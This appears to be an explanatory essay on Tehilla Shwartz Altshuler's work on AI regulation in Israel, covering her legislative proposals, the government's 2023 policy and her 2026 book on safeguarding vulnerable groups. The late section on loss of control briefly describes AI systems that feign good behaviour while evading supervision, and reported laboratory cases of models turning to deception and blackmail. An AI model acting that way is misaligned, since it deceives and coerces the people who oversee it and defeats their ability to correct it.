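Her first book on AI, written with Amir Cahane, a legal researcher at the Hebrew University, came out in July 2023. Its English title in the Israel Democracy Institute's catalogue is *Human, Machine, State: Toward the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, though the institute's biography of her calls it "Humans, Machines and the State". The institute's Hebrew notice describes it as the first book of its kind in Hebrew. It covers what AI is, what it is good for and what people fear from it, particularly when the authorities use it.

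In *Human, Machine, State*, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) propose assessing the danger of an AI system in two steps. Assessors would first consider how dangerous the system could be as designed, and then how well its task matches the outcome people want from it, since a system can do harm outside the role its designers intended.

The later book with Sierra gives an example of why one assessment isn't enough. A company uses AI for the seemingly harmless purpose of reducing customer complaints, but the system could reach its target by withholding certain services from the groups that complain most. Complaints would then fall without service getting better, and an assessor who looked only at the design could easily miss this danger.

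Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler also argue that a system's purpose should affect which models its developers may use, including whether they may use one whose decisions are hard to explain. This is sensible, because an opaque refusal of welfare benefits matters much more than an opaque film recommendation.

Their main institutional proposal is to make the AI regulator a unit of Israel's existing Regulatory Authority for at least the next few years, until the field stabilises. Meanwhile, even without a broad AI law, officials would have to update the statutes on competition and consumer protection, copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement.

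### The case for legislation

She had made a stronger demand seven months earlier, in response to a draft AI policy from the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology. The draft, published on 30 October 2022, relied on "soft" regulation, meaning ethical principles and voluntary standards. In an opinion dated 24 December, Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues (2022) welcomed the draft as thorough professional work but argued that AI regulation should rest on legislation as a matter of principle.

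Their main reason was that voluntary rules depend on the goodwill of companies. Some ethical principles suit a company because customers want reliable products, but following others can cost it money. A firm that sells credit scores, for example, may have little reason to check whether its system discriminates, especially if outsiders can't see how it works.

They gave the example of facial recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or limited sales of the technology to police in 2020, but Clearview AI carried on, and journalists found in 2021 that police in at least 24 countries had used its product. By holding back, the three large companies mostly left more of the market to a smaller one whose whole business was facial recognition.

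Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues also argued that without binding rules, Israel could become a "backyard" for testing tools that other countries forbid. They cited a 2022 study which found that data protection laws in Europe and California were associated with a move of clinical trials to countries with weaker protections. This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the laws caused the move, and running a clinical trial is quite different from training an AI model.

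At a minimum, they wanted Israel to adopt the bans in the European Union's proposed AI law, including those on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement and on "social scoring", where public bodies rate how trustworthy people are. They would allow exceptions only for national security, and the security agencies would have to show a need and act proportionately. They also objected that the draft covered only the private sector, although public bodies develop, buy and use AI too.

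They wrote that bans could be temporary, and that the government could use soft rules for flexibility while it drafted a statute, as long as soft rules did not become the goal. This partly addresses the objection that a law written in late 2022 would have aged badly because AI changed so much soon afterwards.

### What the government did

The government did not take this advice. On 13 December 2023 the science minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed a policy paper that became Israel's official AI policy. According to *Proactive caution*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Israel chose for the time being to do without AI legislation and rely on existing regulatory frameworks, soft law and internationally accepted principles. IAPP also notes that high-tech contributes 18 percent of Israel's GDP, nearly twice the share in the United States. That probably helps explain why ministers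 were reluctant to burden the industry.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* reports that the government had earlier allocated 550 million shekels, about $146 million, to a national AI plan. The plan's aims included a supercomputing centre, better language processing in Hebrew and Arabic, and a regulatory environment that "facilitates the development of AI".

Israel still regulates AI sector by sector. Legal 500, a guide to law firms, treats the December 2023 paper as the country's AI policy and reports that Israeli law has no single definition of AI. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande describes a draft directive from the Israel Securities Authority that would require licensed investment advisers and portfolio managers to assess and control the risks of the AI they use. The 2026 disclosure rules for election deepfakes are another example. This approach resembles the book's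 advice to update existing statutes, but there is no evidence that the book influenced it.

Israel has also begun to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel* (Cahane and Sierra, 2025), by her two co-authors on the AI books, documents them. In the 2022 opinion, Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues had pointed out that sandboxes are less attractive to companies when combined with soft law, because companies join them to get relief from binding rules and there may be few such rules to begin with.

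### Safeguarding and its four layers

The 2026 book is more about what happens to people who use AI than about which body should regulate it. Shwartz Altshuler wrote it with Michael Sierra, a lawyer and doctoral student at the Hebrew University. They build it around the Hebrew word *muganut*, or safeguarding, which means being protected from harm when dealing with AI systems. In their full definition, legal, moral, educational, technological and social measures protect people's essential resources, such as their bodies, minds, property and reputations, from technology whose design allows harm and from people who misuse it.

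Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra found no exact English equivalent. "Safeguarding" mostly refers to protecting children and other vulnerable groups, "resilience" to recovering from harm, and "cyber security" to protecting computer systems. They suggest "digital shielding", "techno-social protection" and "digital safeness", but concede that none is quite right. They use "Safeguarding" on the English title page.

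Safeguarding is broader than the nearest rule in European law. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Safeguarding applies to everyone and includes harm that builds up too slowly for any single moment to look significant.

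To analyse a case, the authors work through four layers, starting with the technology. They distinguish five kinds:

- **Predictive systems** estimate future outcomes from past data, such as which pupils are likely to drop out of school.
- **Generative and multimodal AI** produces text, images, sound or video, and can combine several of these.
- **AI agents** carry out tasks. An agent doesn't just suggest a flight but books it, fills in the forms and updates the calendar.
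- **Affective computing** tries to recognise emotions from signs such as facial expression, tone of voice and heart rate, and to respond to them.
- **Spatial computing** ties digital information to physical places, for example through smart glasses that show details about a passer-by.

These categories describe how a system works rather than what it is sold for, because products in different markets can do the same kind of harm. The authors expect combinations of the five to spread through daily life over the next two to five years.

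The next layer is vulnerability, a person's exposure to harm from technology or its misuse. It can be physical, emotional, cognitive, financial or social. Cognitive vulnerability is the risk that people lose the ability to tell what is real, or that they gradually lose skills such as reasoning and problem-solving because they leave the work to a machine.

The authors rate each vulnerability by its source, immediacy, scope and likelihood. The source is "systemic" if the harm comes from the product's own design or business model, and "malicious" if someone is abusing the product. For example, a voice-cloning scam is malicious and immediate, while an app that keeps users talking because the company profits from their attention is systemic and slow.

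Then come the people affected. The book covers children and teenagers, the ultra-Orthodox, Arab citizens of Israel and older people. Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra object that most policy documents assume a given harm affects everyone alike, and they describe how similar systems could fail different groups:

- A system that looks for pupils at risk of dropping out could recommend removing a child from school on the basis of address and attendance, without offering any support.
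- A health provider's system that maximises patient satisfaction could refer too few ultra-Orthodox men to psychiatrists, because past records reflect a stigma.
- A city's system that allocates services by past use could give Arab residents less because they received less before.

All three cases are hypothetical, but they are useful because they show that harm can happen without anyone intending it. They also show why a general warning about "bias" wouldn't help much, since each case needs a different remedy: support for the pupil, better medical data, and a new way of measuring what a neighbourhood needs.

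The final layer is intervention, which includes legislation and enforcement, education, safer design, research, and using technology to counter technology. The authors rank the options by how much they depend on partners, whether they are affordable and practical, how quickly they work, how deeply they change things, and whether they have succeeded before.

### A companion for an older person

The discussion of "smart companions" for older people illustrates the four layers. A smart companion is a chatbot, such as Replika, or a robot, such as the seal-shaped PARO, that keeps someone company.

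The main technology is affective computing, usually combined with generative AI. An AI companion can detect sadness in someone's voice and adjust its reply. This can be comforting, but its makers design it to create an emotional bond, which can encourage dependence or an illusion of intimacy.

Emotional vulnerability is therefore the most obvious kind, but there are others. A companion that carries hidden advertising can exploit the user's attachment to sell things, which is a financial risk, and one that gives dangerous medical advice can cause physical harm. On the book's scale, dependence would count as systemic and slow, because it comes from the product working as intended.

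The group matters because a companion may be an isolated older person's only regular company. Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra expect health organisations to promote these products because they have medical benefits and save money. They also point out that commercial companions mainly serve people who are comfortable with technology, so someone who speaks only Arabic, for example, may not find a suitable one.

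They propose several interventions:

- A quality mark would set stricter standards for products designed for emotional closeness than for ordinary voice assistants like Alexa. It would require clear disclosure of hidden advertising, data collection and emotional marketing.
- A companion would explain its suggestions, for example by answering the question "Why did you suggest I call my daughter now?" It would also encourage breaks and contact with other people.
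- Health funds or the state could subsidise companions for people who are lonely, ill or without family support, including versions adapted to different languages and cultures.
- Public bodies would make usability tests with older users a condition of buying AI products.

The last idea is probably the most practical, because public bodies provide most care for older people in Israel. A ministry can put a condition in a tender without waiting for the Knesset to pass an AI law. This also avoids some of the problems with voluntary rules that she identified in 2022, since a company that ignores the condition loses the contract.

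Another proposal, which is harder to accept, would have an AI companion alert the family, social services or the family doctor if its user showed persistent low mood, talked less or withdrew from others. This could save a life, but the companion would be reporting on someone who confides in it, and the proposal as worded doesn't require the user to agree first. Users may stop making sad remarks if they know their children could hear about them.

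### Acting before the evidence is complete

Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra recognize a tension between protection and paternalism. They appeal to "digital sovereignty", which combines protection with respect for a person's autonomy, and they want older people to help design the products and set the rules. In the chapters on ultra-Orthodox and Arab society, they also call for the communities to take part. They aim to bring the four groups up to the level of protection that the general public has, not to place them under special supervision.

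This answers the charge of paternalism towards groups better than the charge of paternalism towards individuals. A committee of older people could approve the alerts, but a particular 80-year-old might still not want them. None of the book's five tests for ranking interventions measures how much an intervention restricts or exposes the person it is meant to protect, so an alert to the family could score well on all five.

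The authors also acknowledge that they are calling for action before there is solid data. They deliberately adopt what they call a "no choice" position, arguing that doing nothing can itself be a risky choice when technology moves this fast. They present their risk ratings as a guide for comparing problems and setting priorities, not as scientific measurements, and the rating charts carry a note that the markings are only illustrative.

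They are right that waiting has drawbacks, since children who form attachments to chatbots now won't benefit from a study that comes out in ten years. But the "no choice" argument supports acting without showing which action to take. It works well for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a label that discloses advertising. It works less well for the alerts, or for a proposal to notify relatives automatically about activity in an older person's bank account. Those proposals need better evidence than a label does, because people can't get their privacy back if the measure turns out to be a mistake.

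The book's evidence comes from published research and from interviews with the institute's experts, including specialists on ultra-Orthodox and Arab society. The authors used two AI research tools, ChatGPT's Deep Research and Genspark, but state that they did the research and writing themselves. Joint Israel, a large social welfare organisation, funded the study with support from the Maurice and Vivienne Wohl foundation. The book's many proposals for new services suit a social welfare funder, though nothing suggests that Joint Israel dictated them.

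Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra's sources run to autumn 2025, with a few later additions. They argue that their principles will outlast particular products. This is fair for a problem like hidden advertising in an AI companion, which can arise whatever model runs it. It is less true of their account of what AI systems can do, which relies mainly on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, from early 2025, although they knew of the February 2026 edition.

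### Everyday harm and loss of control

The authors argue that many discussions of AI concentrate on "systemic risks" or "existential threats" and tend to neglect "the concrete human experience of vulnerability". They ask instead what kinds of harm AI makes possible to the body, the mind, property and social life.

They therefore leave out several large subjects, including the labour market, energy, autonomous weapons and AI escaping human control. They describe these as enormous risks to states, societies and individuals, but ones that fall outside their narrow definition of safeguarding.

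The complaint about neglect is only partly fair, because the safety report covers scams, deepfakes, privacy and bias as well as loss of control, and the book takes much of its material on everyday harm from it. Shwartz Altshuler should know the report well, since she discloses that she was one of its 96 contributors. It would be fairer to say that such reports sort dangers by type and seldom show how they affect a particular person, which the book does well.

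Loss of control is also hard to leave out. The book's background chapter describes two forms of it. In the "passive" form, people rely so completely on a system they don't understand that they stop using their own judgment, which is very close to cognitive vulnerability, one of the book's main subjects. In the "active" form, a system learns to look well behaved while it acts differently and avoids supervision. The same chapter cites a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that its models had turned to deception and blackmail in laboratory experiments after receiving bad training signals.

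The "no choice" argument also applies here. If uncertainty doesn't justify waiting when the danger is emotional dependence, it hardly justifies waiting when the danger is a system that people can't stop. Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra could reasonably defend their narrow scope by replying that no book can cover everything and that other researchers are working on control, but that wouldn't show that the wider debate has its priorities wrong.

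### Column and essays

Shwartz Altshuler also writes a monthly column on regulation and technology for the magazine of TheMarker, an Israeli business newspaper.

She has written in English for The Forward, an American Jewish news outlet. Her essay "Antisemitism is no longer just an ideology — it's an economic model" calls for regulation, "not education", to fight an economy of hate that AI fuels. If spreading hatred is profitable, teaching people to recognise it does not remove the profit. The essay takes a harder line than the 2026 book, which lists antisemitism among the social harms of AI but includes education alongside regulation in its response to them.
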